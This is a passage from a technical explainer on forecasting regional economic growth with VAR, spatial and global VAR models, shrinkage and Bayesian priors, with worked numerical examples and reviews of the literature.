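The factor $1 + k/T$ is a large-sample result. Samaranayake and Hasza (1988), in *Properties of Predictors for Multivariate Autoregressive Models with Estimated Parameters*, derived the expected squared error for normally distributed, stationary systems, but only up to terms of order $1/T$. Omitting the higher-order terms tends to understate the expected squared error of models with many coefficients. If the regressors were independent draws from a normal distribution, instead of lags, the exact factor for 11 coefficients and 80 observations would be 1.16, not 1.14, and the break-even cut would be 11.7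 percent. For the 25 coefficients of the ten-region VARX with two lags and two signals, the exact factor would be 1.46, not 1.31.

Lütkepohl checked the approximation by simulating 1,000 datasets from a two-variable VAR with two lags. With 30 observations, 95 percent forecast intervals contained about 90 percent of outcomes if they ignored estimation error and about 93 percent if they allowed for it. With 100 observations, both kinds contained close to 95 percent.

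The rule also applies only to forecasts one period ahead. In the West German model, estimation error added 9.6 percent to the expected squared error for investment one quarter ahead but only 6.1 percent two quarters ahead. Investment growth was not very persistent, so the two-quarter forecast was already close to the average and depended less on the estimated coefficients. In a more persistent system, the error added by estimation can grow with the horizon. Unit roots and coefficients that change over time need separate treatment, and shrinkage reduces the error from estimating extra coefficients. For forecasts several periods ahead from a misspecified VAR, the method of González-Casasús and Schorfheide is a better guide.

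### Correlated shocks and joint estimation

When every equation has the same regressors, estimating the equations together by generalized least squares gives exactly the same coefficients, and therefore the same point forecasts, as estimating each one separately by least squares. This is true even when the shocks are correlated, although generalized least squares takes account of the correlation between errors. Lütkepohl credits this result to Zellner (1962).

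To see why, suppose North's shocks happened to be high in quarters that followed strong growth in North. Least squares will then overstate North's coefficient on its own past. If South's shocks are correlated with North's, they were probably high in those quarters too, and a forecaster who could see this pattern could correct North's coefficient. But South's equation also contains North's past growth, so least squares fits the pattern through South's coefficients. This leaves South's residuals uncorrelated with every regressor, so they can't help to correct North's equation.

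Joint estimation matters when the equations have different regressors. If South's equation leaves out North's past growth, the pattern remains visible in South's residuals. Zellner's method for this case is called seemingly unrelated regressions (SUR) because the equations look separate but have correlated errors. The forecaster estimates each equation by ordinary least squares, uses the residuals to estimate the error covariance matrix, and then re-estimates all the equations jointly with weights based on that matrix.

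SUR usually improves forecasts only slightly. For two AR models with the same coefficient and a shock correlation of 0.6, it cuts the variance of each estimated lag coefficient by about 26 percent in large samples. But with 80 quarters of data, estimation error adds 2.5 percent to the forecast error variance, and the lag coefficient accounts for only 1.25 points of that. SUR therefore lowers the factor from 1.025 to about 1.022. The gain is larger if each equation has many signals of its own. With six in each equation, uncorrelated with those in the other, SUR could lower the error variance by up to about 2.7 percent.

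The forecaster also has to estimate the covariance matrix, which has 55 distinct entries for ten regions. In a short sample, errors in those entries can cancel the gain from SUR. SUR seems most useful for a few regions with strongly correlated shocks and quite different regressors. Joint estimation is also necessary when the forecaster wants to make some coefficients equal across regions or test a restriction that involves several equations.

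### Totals and early releases

The correlation between shocks is still useful after estimation. First, it determines the margin of error for a total. If the forecast errors for North and South each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6, the variance of the error in their sum is

$$1 + 1 + 2 \times 0.6 = 3.2$$

A forecaster who treated the errors as independent would get a variance of 2 and a margin of error about a fifth too narrow. The mistake grows with the number of regions. For ten regions with the same variances and correlations, the correct variance is 64 rather than 10, so the margin of error should be about two and a half times as wide. Even when separate AR models forecast a total well, the forecaster still needs the correlations to measure its uncertainty.

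Second, the correlation lets the forecaster update one region's forecast when another region reports early. With unit variances, the best adjustment to North's forecast is 0.6 times South's forecast error. In the original example, the forecasts are 1.5 percent for North and 0.7 percent for South. If South reports growth of 1.0 percent, the forecaster raises North's forecast by 0.6 × 0.3 to 1.68 percent. North's error variance falls from 1 to

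$$1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$$

This 36 percent cut is far larger than the few percent from South's lag, and it requires estimating only one more number. But there is no cut if North and South report on the same day, because there is then no forecast left to update. The cut is also smaller if South's first estimate is rough. If that estimate contains measurement error with a variance of 0.25, North's error variance falls only to about 0.71.

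The early information can also come from other indicators. The first figures for American state employment come from a survey, and statisticians align them with administrative records 5 to 16 months later. The revisions can be large enough to change the picture of a state's economy. *Predicting Benchmarked US State Employment Data in Real Time* (Brave, Gascon and colleagues, 2021) presents a model that predicts the revised figures using a description of the revision process and other current state-level labour market indicators.

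### Forecasting a total from its regions

Sometimes the forecaster wants only the total, such as national employment, and has to decide whether regional data are worth using at all. Giacomini and Granger (2004), in *Aggregation of Space-Time Processes*, compared four methods. The forecaster can fit one model to the total, or can forecast each region and add up the results, using separate univariate models, an unrestricted VAR or a space-time autoregression. The last of these is

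$$y_t = \phi y_{t-1} + \psi W y_{t-1} + u_t$$

where $W$ contains fixed spatial weights that turn the other regions' growth into a neighbour average. Each region's growth depends on its own past through $\phi$ and on its neighbours' past through $\psi$.

The theory assumes that this equation generated the data, so every region has the same two coefficients, the forecaster knows the weights, and one lag is enough. The main formula also treats the shocks as independent across regions, with equal variance. These conditions favour the space-time model. With ten regions and 80 quarters, it has 800 observations for estimating two coefficients.

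If the coefficients are known, the VAR and the space-time model give the same forecast, and neither of the other methods can beat it. Estimation changes the ranking. Arbia, Bee and Espa, in *Aggregation of regional economic time series with different spatial correlation structures*, give Giacomini and Granger's approximation for the total from an estimated VAR with $K$ regions:

$$\text{MSFE} \approx K\sigma^2 \left(1 + \frac{K}{T}\right)$$

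This is the same break-even rule, because a VAR with one lag and no constants has $K$ coefficients per equation. In large samples, the estimated VAR forecasts the total less accurately than the space-time model, which captures the same links with far fewer coefficients.

A model of the total also beats the VAR if the system is "poolable", meaning that the past total contains everything in the regions' past that helps to predict the future total. In the space-time model, this requires every region to have the same combined weight in the other regions' averages. Four regions in a square, each with two neighbours, meet this condition, but a larger grid doesn't because regions in the middle and at the edge have different combined weights.

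North and South happen to be poolable if the total is the simple sum of their growth rates. An extra point of growth in North adds 0.5 points to North's growth and 0.1 to South's next quarter. An extra point in South adds 0.2 to North's and 0.4 to South's. Either way, next quarter's total rises by 0.6, so the forecast of the total doesn't depend on where the growth occurred. The table gives the expected squared error for the total, again without the signal and with independent shocks of variance 1. Each equation in the last column includes a constant.

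| Method | Known coefficients | Estimated from 80 quarters |
|---|---|---|
| One model of the total | 2.000 | 2.050 |
| Two separate AR models | 2.053 | 2.105 |
| Joint VAR | 2.000 | 2.075 |

South's past improves the forecast for North, but neither region's past improves the forecast for the total once the model includes the total's own past. A forecaster who publishes figures for both regions may therefore want a joint model, even if a simple model of the total forecasts the total best.

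This result depends on the weights. If North is twice as large as South, the effect of a point of growth in each region on the total is no longer proportional to the region's size, so the past total leaves out some useful information. In practice the weights also change as regions grow at different rates. *Forecasting Nonlinear Aggregates and Aggregates with Time-varying Weights* notes that much of the theory assumes the weights are fixed.

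Engemann, Hernández-Murillo and Owyang (2011) note in *Regional Aggregation in Forecasting* that Giacomini and Granger could rank the space-time model above the estimated VAR on theoretical grounds, but could not determine in general whether links between regions add enough information to beat a univariate forecast. The answer depends on how strong the spillovers are, how long the sample is and how well the chosen weights describe the links.

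Giacomini and Granger therefore used simulations and concluded that ignoring even weak spatial correlation leads to very inaccurate forecasts. Arbia and colleagues extended the simulations to as many as 64 regions, fitting each model to 200 periods and testing it on the next 100. With $\phi$ and $\psi$ both at 0.1 and 49 regions, the space-time model had the smallest errors in 70 percent of the simulated datasets, the model of the total in 17 percent, separate univariate models in 9 percent and the unrestricted VAR in fewer than 1 percent. These percentages show how often each method was the most accurate, but not how much the methods differed in accuracy.

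The two sets of simulations seem to conflict on poolable systems. Giacomini and Granger found a benefit in forecasting the total directly. But in Arbia and colleagues' four-region case, the space-time model was most accurate in 36 to 45 percent of datasets and the model of the total in only 15 to 24 percent. In both studies, the space-time model had the same form as the process that generated the data. The space-time model's advantage should be smaller in practice, because real regions won't all share the same two coefficients and the forecaster has to guess the weights.

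In *Spatial Aggregation of STAR(11) Models*, Gehman and Wei (2014) simulated 16 regions, combined them into one to eight larger areas, and compared forecasts from the combined data with forecasts from all 16 regions. None of these systems was exactly poolable. Using only the combined data usually raised the MSFE by about 1 percent or less, but the increase reached 3 to 5 percent or slightly more when the spillover coefficient $\psi$ was 0.8. A coefficient that large would be unusual in regional growth data, so regional detail seems to improve forecasts of most totals only slightly, even when the forecaster knows the right weights.

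## Linking regions through neighbour averages

Ten regions have 90 possible links between them, too many to estimate well from 80 quarters of data. Spatial weights reduce the number by fixing in advance how much each region counts in the others' neighbour averages. For region $i$, the average is

$$y^*_{it} = \sum_{j} w_{ij}\, y_{jt}, \qquad w_{ii} = 0$$

The weight of region $j$ in region $i$'s average is $w_{ij}$, and each region's weights normally add up to one. If region $i$'s growth has a coefficient of $\psi_i$ on last quarter's average, the implied coefficient on region $j$'s growth in that quarter is $\psi_i w_{ij}$. The forecaster estimates how strongly region $i$ responds to the others as a group, and the weights fix how that response is divided among them.

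With ten regions, one variable and two lags, using neighbour averages leaves far fewer coefficients to estimate. The last column gives the break-even cut in error variance for 80 quarters of data, assuming a constant in each equation and independent shocks.

| Model | Lag coefficients | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Full VAR | 200 | 17.8% |
| Own and neighbour effects specific to each region | 40 | 2.4% |
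| Own effects specific to each region, neighbour effects shared | 22 | 0.2% |
| No links | 20 | |

With only two regions there is nothing to save, because North's neighbour average is simply South's growth.

Using the wrong weights loses information. Suppose North responds to one region with a coefficient of 0.2 and not at all to another, but the forecaster gives each a weight of one half. If the two regions' growth rates are uncorrelated and equally variable, using the average reduces the error variance by only half as much as using the right region alone. If their growth rates have a correlation of 0.6, the reduction is 80 percent as large. Poorly chosen weights therefore lose less information when the other regions move together.

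### Borders, distance, trade and commuting

| Weights based on | Usual rule | Change over time? | Depend on regional growth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared borders | Equal weight for every adjoining region | Only when boundaries move | No |
| Distance | Proportional to 1/distance | No | No |
| Trade | Share of the region's trade | Yes | Yes |
| Commuting | Share of the region's commuters | Slowly | Yes |

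If North is 50 km from one region and 200 km from another, the distance weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Schanne and colleagues prefer borders and distance for forecasting because the forecaster knows the future weights. Trade weights may depend on the growth being forecast. If South's economy booms, North will probably sell more there, and South's weight in North's average will rise. Commuting weights have the same problem, because people change where they work when jobs or house prices change.

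Defining neighbours by shared borders can leave out important links between regions. In *Spatial and Temporal Diffusion of House Prices in the UK*, Holly, Pesaran and Yamagata (2010) used borders for most regions, but London borders only the Outer Metropolitan region that surrounds it. Among people who travelled out to work from towns with many commuters, about 64 percent came from the Outer Metropolitan region and most of the others came from the next ring, the Outer South East. They therefore counted both rings as London's neighbours.

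A compromise is to use trade or commuting weights from before the forecast period. Pesaran, Schuermann and Smith (2008), in *Forecasting Economic and Financial Variables with Global VARs*, used average trade from 2001 to 2003 for their 2004 forecasts and from 2002 to 2004 for their 2005 forecasts. This allows for gradual changes without using future data. Chudik and Pesaran (2014), in *Theory and Practice of GVAR Modeling*, consider this updating especially important for China, whose trade shares changed a lot.

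The right weights also depend on what the average is for. If it mainly stands in for a common driver, Chudik and Pesaran show that equal weights work as well as any others when there are many regions. To capture spillovers among a moderate number of regions, they recommend weights that reflect actual ties, such as trade.

Martin and Crespo Cuaresma (2016), in *Weighting schemes in global VAR modelling*, compared 15 weighting schemes for 33 countries in forecasts from mid-2011 to early 2013. The table gives the MSFE for GDP divided by that of the model with trade weights, calculated from their published root MSFEs.

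| Weights | 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 4 quarters | 8 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1.17 | 1.10 | 1.19 | 1.95 |
| Trade costs | 1.17 | 1.32 | 1.09 | 0.62 |
| Inward portfolio investment | 1.53 | 1.37 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Trade for GDP and inflation, inward portfolio investment for financial variables | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.44 |

Across all variables, trade weights usually did worse than the alternatives, and no scheme was best at every horizon. Distance weights gave the smallest errors one quarter ahead and by far the largest eight quarters ahead. But the test covered only eight quarters, so each eight-quarter result comes from a single date, and the weights used data from all of 2011, including part of the test period. With 15 schemes tested, one was likely to do well by chance. A regional forecaster would do better to choose one or two schemes for economic reasons, such as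 borders and past commuting, and test only those.

### The space-time autoregression

Giacomini and Granger's space-time autoregression uses only past neighbour averages. With a constant and separate coefficients for each region, it becomes

$$y_{it} = c_i + \phi_i\, y_{i,t-1} + \psi_i\, y^*_{i,t-1} + u_{it}$$

The forecaster calculates every region's neighbour average for each past quarter, then regresses each region's growth on its own lag and the lagged neighbour average. Further lags and exogenous variables enter as additional regressors. If the regions share a single $\psi$, the forecaster estimates their equations together. Sharing $\psi$ helps when the sample is short, but Schanne and colleagues let the coefficients differ across regions because German labour markets behave so differently.

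To forecast several quarters ahead, the forecaster predicts all the regions, calculates new averages from the predictions and repeats. Suppose a third region, Centre, lies between North and South, which don't touch. With border weights, Centre is the whole of North's average and of South's, while Centre's average gives North and South half each. Let $\phi$ be 0.4 and $\psi$ be 0.3 everywhere, with no constants. If growth is 2 percent in North, 0 in Centre and 1 percent in South, the forecasts are

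- North: 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.8
- Centre: 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45
- South: 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.4

The next quarter's forecast for North is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.455. South now affects North's forecast through Centre, although North and South have no direct link.

### Building a global VAR

A global VAR can also include the current value of the neighbour average. Pesaran, Schuermann and Weiner introduced the global VAR in *Modelling Regional Interdependencies Using a Global Error-Correcting Macroeconometric Model*. According to Chudik and Pesaran, it was first developed after the 1997 Asian financial crisis to estimate how global economic shocks would affect banks' losses. The units are usually countries, but the same steps work for regions.

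The forecaster begins with a small VARX for each region. With one variable per region, it is

$$y_{it} = c_i + \sum_{\ell=1}^{p} \phi_{i\ell}\, y_{i,t-\ell} + \sum_{\ell=0}^{p} \lambda_{i\ell}\, y^*_{i,t-\ell} + \sum_{\ell=0}^{s} b_{i\ell}'\, x_{t-\ell} + e_{it}$$

The terms after the constant are the region's own lags, the current and past neighbour averages, and the outside signals. The forecaster estimates each region's equation separately, treating the neighbour average like another outside signal. In an error-correction version, the region can also adjust to a long-run gap between its own level and its neighbours'.

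The next step is to stack the equations. Let $W$ be the table of weights, so that $Wy_t$ contains all the neighbour averages. Let $\Phi_\ell$ and $\Lambda_\ell$ be tables with the regions' own and neighbour coefficients on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Moving the current averages to the left gives

$$G_0\, y_t = c + \sum_{\ell=1}^{p} (\Phi_\ell + \Lambda_\ell W)\, y_{t-\ell} + \sum_{\ell=0}^{s} B_\ell\, x_{t-\ell} + e_t, \qquad G_0 = I - \Lambda_0 W$$

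where $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of $G_0$ leaves only $y_t$ on the left:

$$y_t = G_0^{-1}\left[c + \sum_{\ell=1}^{p} (\Phi_\ell + \Lambda_\ell W)\, y_{t-\ell} + \sum_{\ell=0}^{s} B_\ell\, x_{t-\ell} + e_t\right]$$

The forecaster can use this model like any other VARX. When each region has several variables, $y_{it}$ becomes a vector and each variable has its own neighbour average, but the steps are the same.

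### Why the current average needs an inverse

The original example with North and South could have come from a global VAR with these equations:

$$y_{N,t} = 0.45\, y_{N,t-1} + 0.5\, y_{S,t} + 0.25\, x_t$$

$$y_{S,t} = 0.36\, y_{S,t-1} + 0.2\, y_{N,t} + 0.04\, x_t$$

To forecast North's growth next quarter, the forecaster needs South's growth next quarter, which in turn depends on North's. Using this quarter's growth of 2 and 1 percent instead gives forecasts of 1.65 for North and 0.8 for South. These are wrong because the coefficients of 0.5 and 0.2 apply to growth in the same quarter. The forecaster has to solve both equations at once. Here

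$$G_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G_0^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.9} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

With a signal of 1, the known terms are 0.45 × 2 + 0.25 = 1.15 for North and 0.36 × 1 + 0.04 = 0.40 for South. The forecasts are

- North: (1.15 + 0.5 × 0.40) / 0.9 = 1.5
- South: (0.2 × 1.15 + 0.40) / 0.9 = 0.7

These match the original forecasts, and multiplying out the whole system gives back the original $A_1$ and $B_0$. The regional equations contain no lagged spillovers, but the solved system has lagged spillovers of 0.2 and 0.1. Solving also mixes the errors, so if $e_N$ and $e_S$ are independent with equal variances, the forecast errors for North and South have a correlation of 0.61.

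When every $\lambda_{i0}$ is below one in absolute value and each region's weights are positive and add up to one, the inverse exists and equals

$$G_0^{-1} = I + \Lambda_0 W + (\Lambda_0 W)^2 + \dots$$

Each term is another round of effects, first from neighbours, then from neighbours' neighbours, and so on. If the coefficients are close to one, the rounds fade slowly, and small errors in estimating the coefficients cause large errors in the estimated total effect. With both coefficients at 0.9, a one-point shock to North raises North's growth by about 5.3 points in total. With both at 0.95, the total is about 10.3 points.

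Sometimes the inverse doesn't exist. This can happen when a common driver moves every region and the forecaster relates each region to the same overall average. Regions that respond strongly have coefficients above one and the others have coefficients below one, but the weighted average of the coefficients is one. The equations then describe how each region moves relative to the average, but not how the average itself moves. Chudik and Pesaran recommend adding a separate equation that forecasts the average from its own past. In the simulations they report, the extra equation did no harm when the inverse existed and could improve forecasts considerably when it didn't.

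#### Leaving the current average out

The forecaster can avoid the inverse by using only lagged averages, as Schanne and colleagues did. They cited Kelejian and Prucha's *The relative efficiencies of various predictors in spatial econometric models* (2007) as showing that a forecast without the current average is typically more precise. The paper doesn't show that, because none of its comparisons leaves the current average out of the model.

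Kelejian and Prucha studied how to predict one region's outcome when the outcomes of the other 99 in the same period are available. They treated the coefficients as known and varied the strength of the links. The efficiency of a prediction is the best prediction's average squared error divided by that prediction's average squared error. The inverse-based prediction, which ignores the other regions' outcomes, had an average efficiency of 4 percent when each region had four neighbours and 12 percent when each had 16. Plugging in the neighbours' actual outcomes raised these averages to 35 and 65 percent.

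The 4 percent figure is largely due to one extreme case, with very strong links in both the outcomes and the errors. Without that case, the figure is about 23 percent. With a moderate link of 0.4 in the outcomes and none in the errors, the inverse-based prediction was 82 percent as efficient as the best one.

When every region's outcome is still in the future, the inverse-based forecast is the best available if the coefficients are known. The better predictions in these results use data that nobody has yet.

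Leaving out the current average helps estimation because it removes one coefficient per region and avoids the bias described below. The lagged averages can usually capture much of the same information. For North and South they capture all of it, because the solved system is an ordinary VAR with one lag. With more regions, the inverse also links regions that aren't neighbours, and one lagged average can only approximate those links. For a small number of regions, a model with lagged but not current averages seems the better starting point.

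### When neighbour averages are weakly exogenous

Estimating each region separately assumes that its current neighbour average is weakly exogenous. This clearly fails with two regions, because North's shock raises South's growth in the same quarter. When the forecaster regresses North on South, the coefficient therefore partly measures North's effect on South. In the example without the signal, and with independent regional errors of equal variance, least squares would give coefficients of about 0.66 and 0.50 instead of 0.5 and 0.2, even with unlimited data. Solving the system would then give forecasts of 1.35 for North and 0.85 for South, instead of the correct 1.2 and 0.6.

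The bias becomes negligible if there are many regions, none has a large weight in another's average, and errors are only weakly related across regions. A region's shock then has little effect on its neighbour average, and the other regions' separate shocks largely cancel within it. The remaining relation between region $i$'s error and the average of the other regions' errors is

$$\text{Cov}(e_{it}, e^*_{it}) = \sum_j w_{ij}\, \text{Cov}(e_{it}, e_{jt})$$

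The table gives this covariance when every error has a variance of 1.

| Errors | Weights | 10 regions | 50 regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of 0.4 with two neighbours only | Equal for all regions | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Correlation of 0.4 with two neighbours only | One half for each neighbour | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Correlation of 0.4 with every region | Equal for all regions | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Pesaran and colleagues' formal condition on the weights is that the sum of a region's squared weights must approach zero as the number of regions grows. Border weights don't meet this condition, because a region with two neighbours gives each a weight of one half however many other regions there are. Schanne (2015), in *A Global Vector Autoregression (GVAR) model for regional labour markets*, argues that it is enough for the rows and columns of $W$ to have bounded sums, but bounded sums don't prevent a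 single weight from staying large. The problem is less serious in Schanne's own model because it includes only lagged neighbour averages.

Tests on Pesaran and colleagues' data rejected weak exogeneity in only 5 of 153 cases, no more than expected by chance at the 5 percent level. The tests check whether the foreign averages adjust to a country's long-run gaps, so they could miss feedback within the same quarter. The results are also less reassuring for regions, which tend to be fewer and more closely connected than countries.

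### A dominant region

One very influential region can break these conditions even if all the weights are small. Suppose each region's error is half of London's shock plus an independent shock of its own, and every shock has a variance of 1. In an average of many regions, the independent shocks cancel but London's doesn't, so the average keeps a covariance of 0.25 with each region's error, however many regions are added. *Econometric analysis of high dimensional VARs featuring a dominant unit* (Pesaran and Chudik, 2013) describes such a region as the centre of a star-shaped network.

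The solution is to give London its own equation and put its current growth into all the others. Leaving out long-run gaps, the model of Holly and colleagues for London (region 0) and the other regions is

$$y_{0t} = a_0 + \phi_0\, y_{0,t-1} + \psi_0\, y^*_{0,t-1} + e_{0t}$$

$$y_{it} = a_i + \phi_i\, y_{i,t-1} + \psi_i\, y^*_{i,t-1} + \delta_i\, y_{0t} + e_{it}$$

London affects the other regions immediately, but they affect London only after a quarter. The inverse therefore always exists, and the forecaster can predict London first and use that forecast in the other equations. This timing is an assumption, which Holly and colleagues propose checking by adding the residuals from London's equation to another region's equation and testing whether their coefficient is zero. If it isn't, London's current growth is probably related to that region's own shock, and least squares will give a biased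 $\delta_i$.

Holly and colleagues fitted the full model to quarterly real house prices in London and 11 other regions from 1973 to 2008. In models that paired London with each region in turn, long-run gaps had no significant effect on London's prices but affected prices in every other region except the Outer Metropolitan region. The effect of a shock to London prices had mostly faded in London after two years but lasted longer in more distant regions. *Spatial and temporal diffusion of property prices and sales across British regions* applied the same model to the UK house price index and also found a ripple effect.

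Neither result comes from a forecast test. Like any current signal, London's growth improves the other regions' forecasts only if the forecaster can predict it or London's figures come out early.

Other countries may have no dominant region. Schanne tested ten German regions by measuring how quickly the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix grew as regions were added to the system. If one region dominated, the eigenvalue should grow in proportion to the number of regions. It grew more slowly, so Schanne concluded that Germany had no dominant region. But the test was new and its statistical properties were unproven, and an established method, applied separately to employment and unemployment, usually couldn't rule out proportional growth. A national driver would also produce proportional growth, so finding it wouldn't prove that one region dominates.

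In a global VAR for countries, the largest economy may need special treatment too. Pesaran and colleagues determined the oil price inside the US model. They left foreign share prices and interest rates out of that model because tests had rejected the assumption that these variables were weakly exogenous for the United States.

### Checking the weights and the solved system

The forecaster should check that each region's weights add up to one and that no region lacks neighbours, as an island would if weights were based on shared borders. The reciprocal of the sum of squared weights gives the effective number of neighbours. For example, four neighbours weighted 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 are equivalent to about 2.4 equally weighted neighbours. A region that receives a large total weight from the others might be dominant. If the forecasts are just as accurate when re-run with equal or randomly reassigned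 weights, the neighbour average is probably capturing a common driver.

Stability depends on the solved system, because regional equations that look stable on their own can be unstable together. Suppose every region has the same coefficients: $\phi$ on its own lag, $\psi$ on the lagged average and $\lambda$ on the current one. If $\phi$, $\psi$ and $\lambda$ are positive and $\lambda$ is below one, the largest eigenvalue is

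$$\frac{\phi + \psi}{1 - \lambda}$$

With $\phi = 0.4$, $\psi = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, the largest eigenvalue is 0.83 and shocks die out. If $\lambda$ rises to 0.55, the largest eigenvalue is 1.11 and the forecasts explode. A system in levels should have one eigenvalue equal to one for each permanent trend. The model used by Pesaran and colleagues has 134 variables and 63 long-run relations, which leaves 71 such trends, and none of its eigenvalues exceeds one in absolute value.

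The effect of a shock can still grow along a long chain of regions when every eigenvalue is below one in absolute value, a case that Chudik and Pesaran also discuss. Suppose each region's growth depends on its own past with a coefficient of 0.5 and on the previous region's past with a coefficient of 0.6. All the eigenvalues are 0.5, but a permanent one-point rise in the first region's growth eventually raises growth by 1.2 points in the second and about 5.2 in the tenth. In a model with one lag and no current averages, keeping the sum of the absolute own and neighbour coefficients below one in every region prevents this amplification.

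### Thresholds and national factors

Newer models allow the links between regions to vary in strength. *Data forecasting performance evaluation of threshold spatial vector autoregressive with exogenous variables* (2024) lets the coefficients of a spatial VARX switch when a variable crosses a threshold, as might happen in a recession. In simulations with twelve scenarios and 100 generated datasets, the threshold model forecast better than the ordinary spatial VARX when the true relationships were non-linear. But it has to estimate separate coefficients for each regime, and the paper tested it only on simulated data.

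*High-Dimensional Spatial Arbitrage Pricing Theory with Heterogeneous Interactions* (2025) provides evidence from actual data, although its model isn't a VARX. The model combines distance-based links between areas with outside factors from the stock market. In most cases, it predicted US house prices more accurately than a model with the same factors but no spatial links.

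## Shrinking and pooling coefficients

A neighbour average fixes each region's weight before the forecaster looks at the data. Shrinkage instead keeps a separate coefficient for every link. It pulls each estimate towards a reference value, usually zero, and moves imprecise estimates much further than precise ones.

Suppose least squares gives South's past growth a coefficient of 0.30 in North's equation, with a standard error of 0.10. The forecaster expects most such links to be weak, and describes this expectation with a normal distribution that has mean $m = 0$ and standard deviation $v$. Statisticians call this distribution a prior, and methods that combine priors with data are Bayesian. If South's growth is uncorrelated with the other regressors, the combined estimate is

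$$\tilde a = w\,\hat a + (1-w)\,m, \qquad w = \frac{v^2}{v^2 + \text{se}^2}$$

where $\hat a$ is the least-squares estimate and se its standard error. With $v = 0.10$, the weight is one half and the coefficient shrinks to 0.15. With $v = 0.05$, it shrinks to 0.06. Four times as much data would halve the standard error, and with $v = 0.10$ the forecaster would then keep 80 percent of the estimate, or 0.24.

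The true coefficient in the example is 0.2. If the other coefficients are right, the forecast for North is 1.6 percent with the least-squares estimate, 1.45 percent with the estimate of 0.15 and 1.5 percent with the true value.

Shrinkage can make a weak link worth including. In the earlier example with correlated shocks and 80 quarters of data, leaving North out of South's equation reduced forecast accuracy by about 0.9 percent compared with knowing the true coefficient, and estimating the coefficient reduced it by about 1.25 percent. If the forecaster includes the link but multiplies the estimate by 0.42, the expected loss in accuracy is only about 0.5 percent. The best multiple depends on the true coefficient, which is unknown, so in practice the forecaster has to choose the amount of shrinkage for whole groups of coefficients at once.

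### The Minnesota prior

The best-known prior for VARs comes from a 1979 working paper that Robert Litterman wrote for the Minneapolis Fed. Let $a_{ij,\ell}$ be the coefficient on region $j$'s growth $\ell$ periods ago in region $i$'s equation, and $b_{ik}$ the coefficient on signal $k$. The prior means are

$$E(a_{ij,\ell}) = \begin{cases} \delta_i & \text{if } i = j \text{ and } \ell = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad E(b_{ik}) = 0$$

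and, with each signal scaled to have a variance of 1, a common form of the prior variances is

$$\text{Var}(a_{ii,\ell}) = \left(\frac{\lambda_1}{\ell^{\lambda_3}}\right)^2, \qquad \text{Var}(a_{ij,\ell}) = \left(\frac{\lambda_1 \lambda_2}{\ell^{\lambda_3}} \cdot \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_j}\right)^2, \qquad \text{Var}(b_{ik}) = (\lambda_1 \lambda_4 \sigma_i)^2$$

- $\lambda_1$ sets the overall tightness. Smaller values mean more shrinkage.
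- $\lambda_2$ sets the extra shrinkage on other regions' lags.
- $\lambda_3$ sets how quickly the prior tightens at longer lags. With $\lambda_3 = 1$, the variance falls with $1/\ell^2$, which EViews (2023) describes as standard practice.
- $\lambda_4$ sets the shrinkage on outside signals.
- $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ are the error standard deviations from separate AR models. Their ratio adjusts for differences in volatility between regions.

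The defaults in the manual for Stata's *bayes* command are 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 100 for $\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_4$. The table shows their effect when every $\sigma$ is 1 and every estimate has a standard error of 0.10.

| Coefficient | Prior standard deviation | Weight on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Own growth, lag 1 | 0.10 | 50% |
| Own growth, lag 2 | 0.05 | 20% |
| Another region's growth, lag 1 | 0.05 | 20% |
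| Another region's growth, lag 2 | 0.025 | 6% |
| Outside signal | 10 | Over 99% |

Some of these defaults are poor choices for regional growth data. Stata sets $\delta_i$ to 1, which makes each series a random walk under the prior. That is sensible for the level of employment but not for its growth rate. If North's own coefficient is 0.5 and the forecaster shrinks it halfway towards 1, North's forecast rises by half a point. For growth rates, $\delta_i$ should usually be 0 or a modest positive number. The default for outside signals barely shrinks their coefficients, which is harmless with two signals but not with twenty.

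Stata's default version of the prior also omits $\lambda_2$, so it shrinks other regions' lags no more than a region's own. This version is "conjugate", meaning that the combined estimates have an exact formula, which makes them quick to compute. A forecaster who wants to shrink other regions' lags by a different amount has to choose another version.

$\lambda_2$ is the most useful setting for deciding whether to link the regions. As Estima explains, values closer to zero shrink the coefficients on other variables' lags more strongly. At zero, the system becomes separate AR models with exogenous variables, and at one, the prior treats all lags alike. If a value near zero gives the best out-of-sample forecasts, the links probably aren't helping.

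Nicholson and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Robertson and Tallman in which a VAR with the Minnesota prior produced better forecasts than an ordinary VAR, single-series models and traditional multi-equation models. The approach also works for large systems. *Forecasting with Medium and Large Bayesian VARs* (Koop, 2010) compared several priors on 168 American series and found that Bayesian VARs tended to forecast better than factor models, which summarise many series with a few common movements.

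### Spatial priors

The Minnesota prior shrinks the coefficient on a region across the border as much as the coefficient on an equally volatile region at the other end of the country. A forecaster can change this by multiplying $\lambda_2$ by a number that falls with distance. Suppose one region is 50 km from North and another is 200 km away, and their coefficients have prior standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.025. If both coefficients are estimated at 0.30 with a standard error of 0.10, the nearer region's shrinks to 0.15 and the farther one's to about 0.02. If more data cut the standard errors to 0.025 and the estimates stayed at 0.30, the coefficients would shrink only to about 0.28 and 0.15. A strong link to a distant region can therefore remain in the model, whereas fixed border weights would exclude it.

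LeSage and Pan (1995), in *Using Spatial Contiguity as Bayesian Prior Information in Regional Forecasting Models*, built shared borders into the priors of VARs and error-correction models. Models with border information forecast annual farm output in 15 corn-producing American states much better than those without it. *Spatial and sectoral linkages in regional models* found that a "gravity-based" prior gave more accurate forecasts of employment in metropolitan areas in and around Oklahoma than AR models and ordinary VARs did. Gravity models assume that links between two places strengthen with their size and weaken with the distance between them. Part of the gain over the ordinary VARs may come from shrinkage in general, since they had none.

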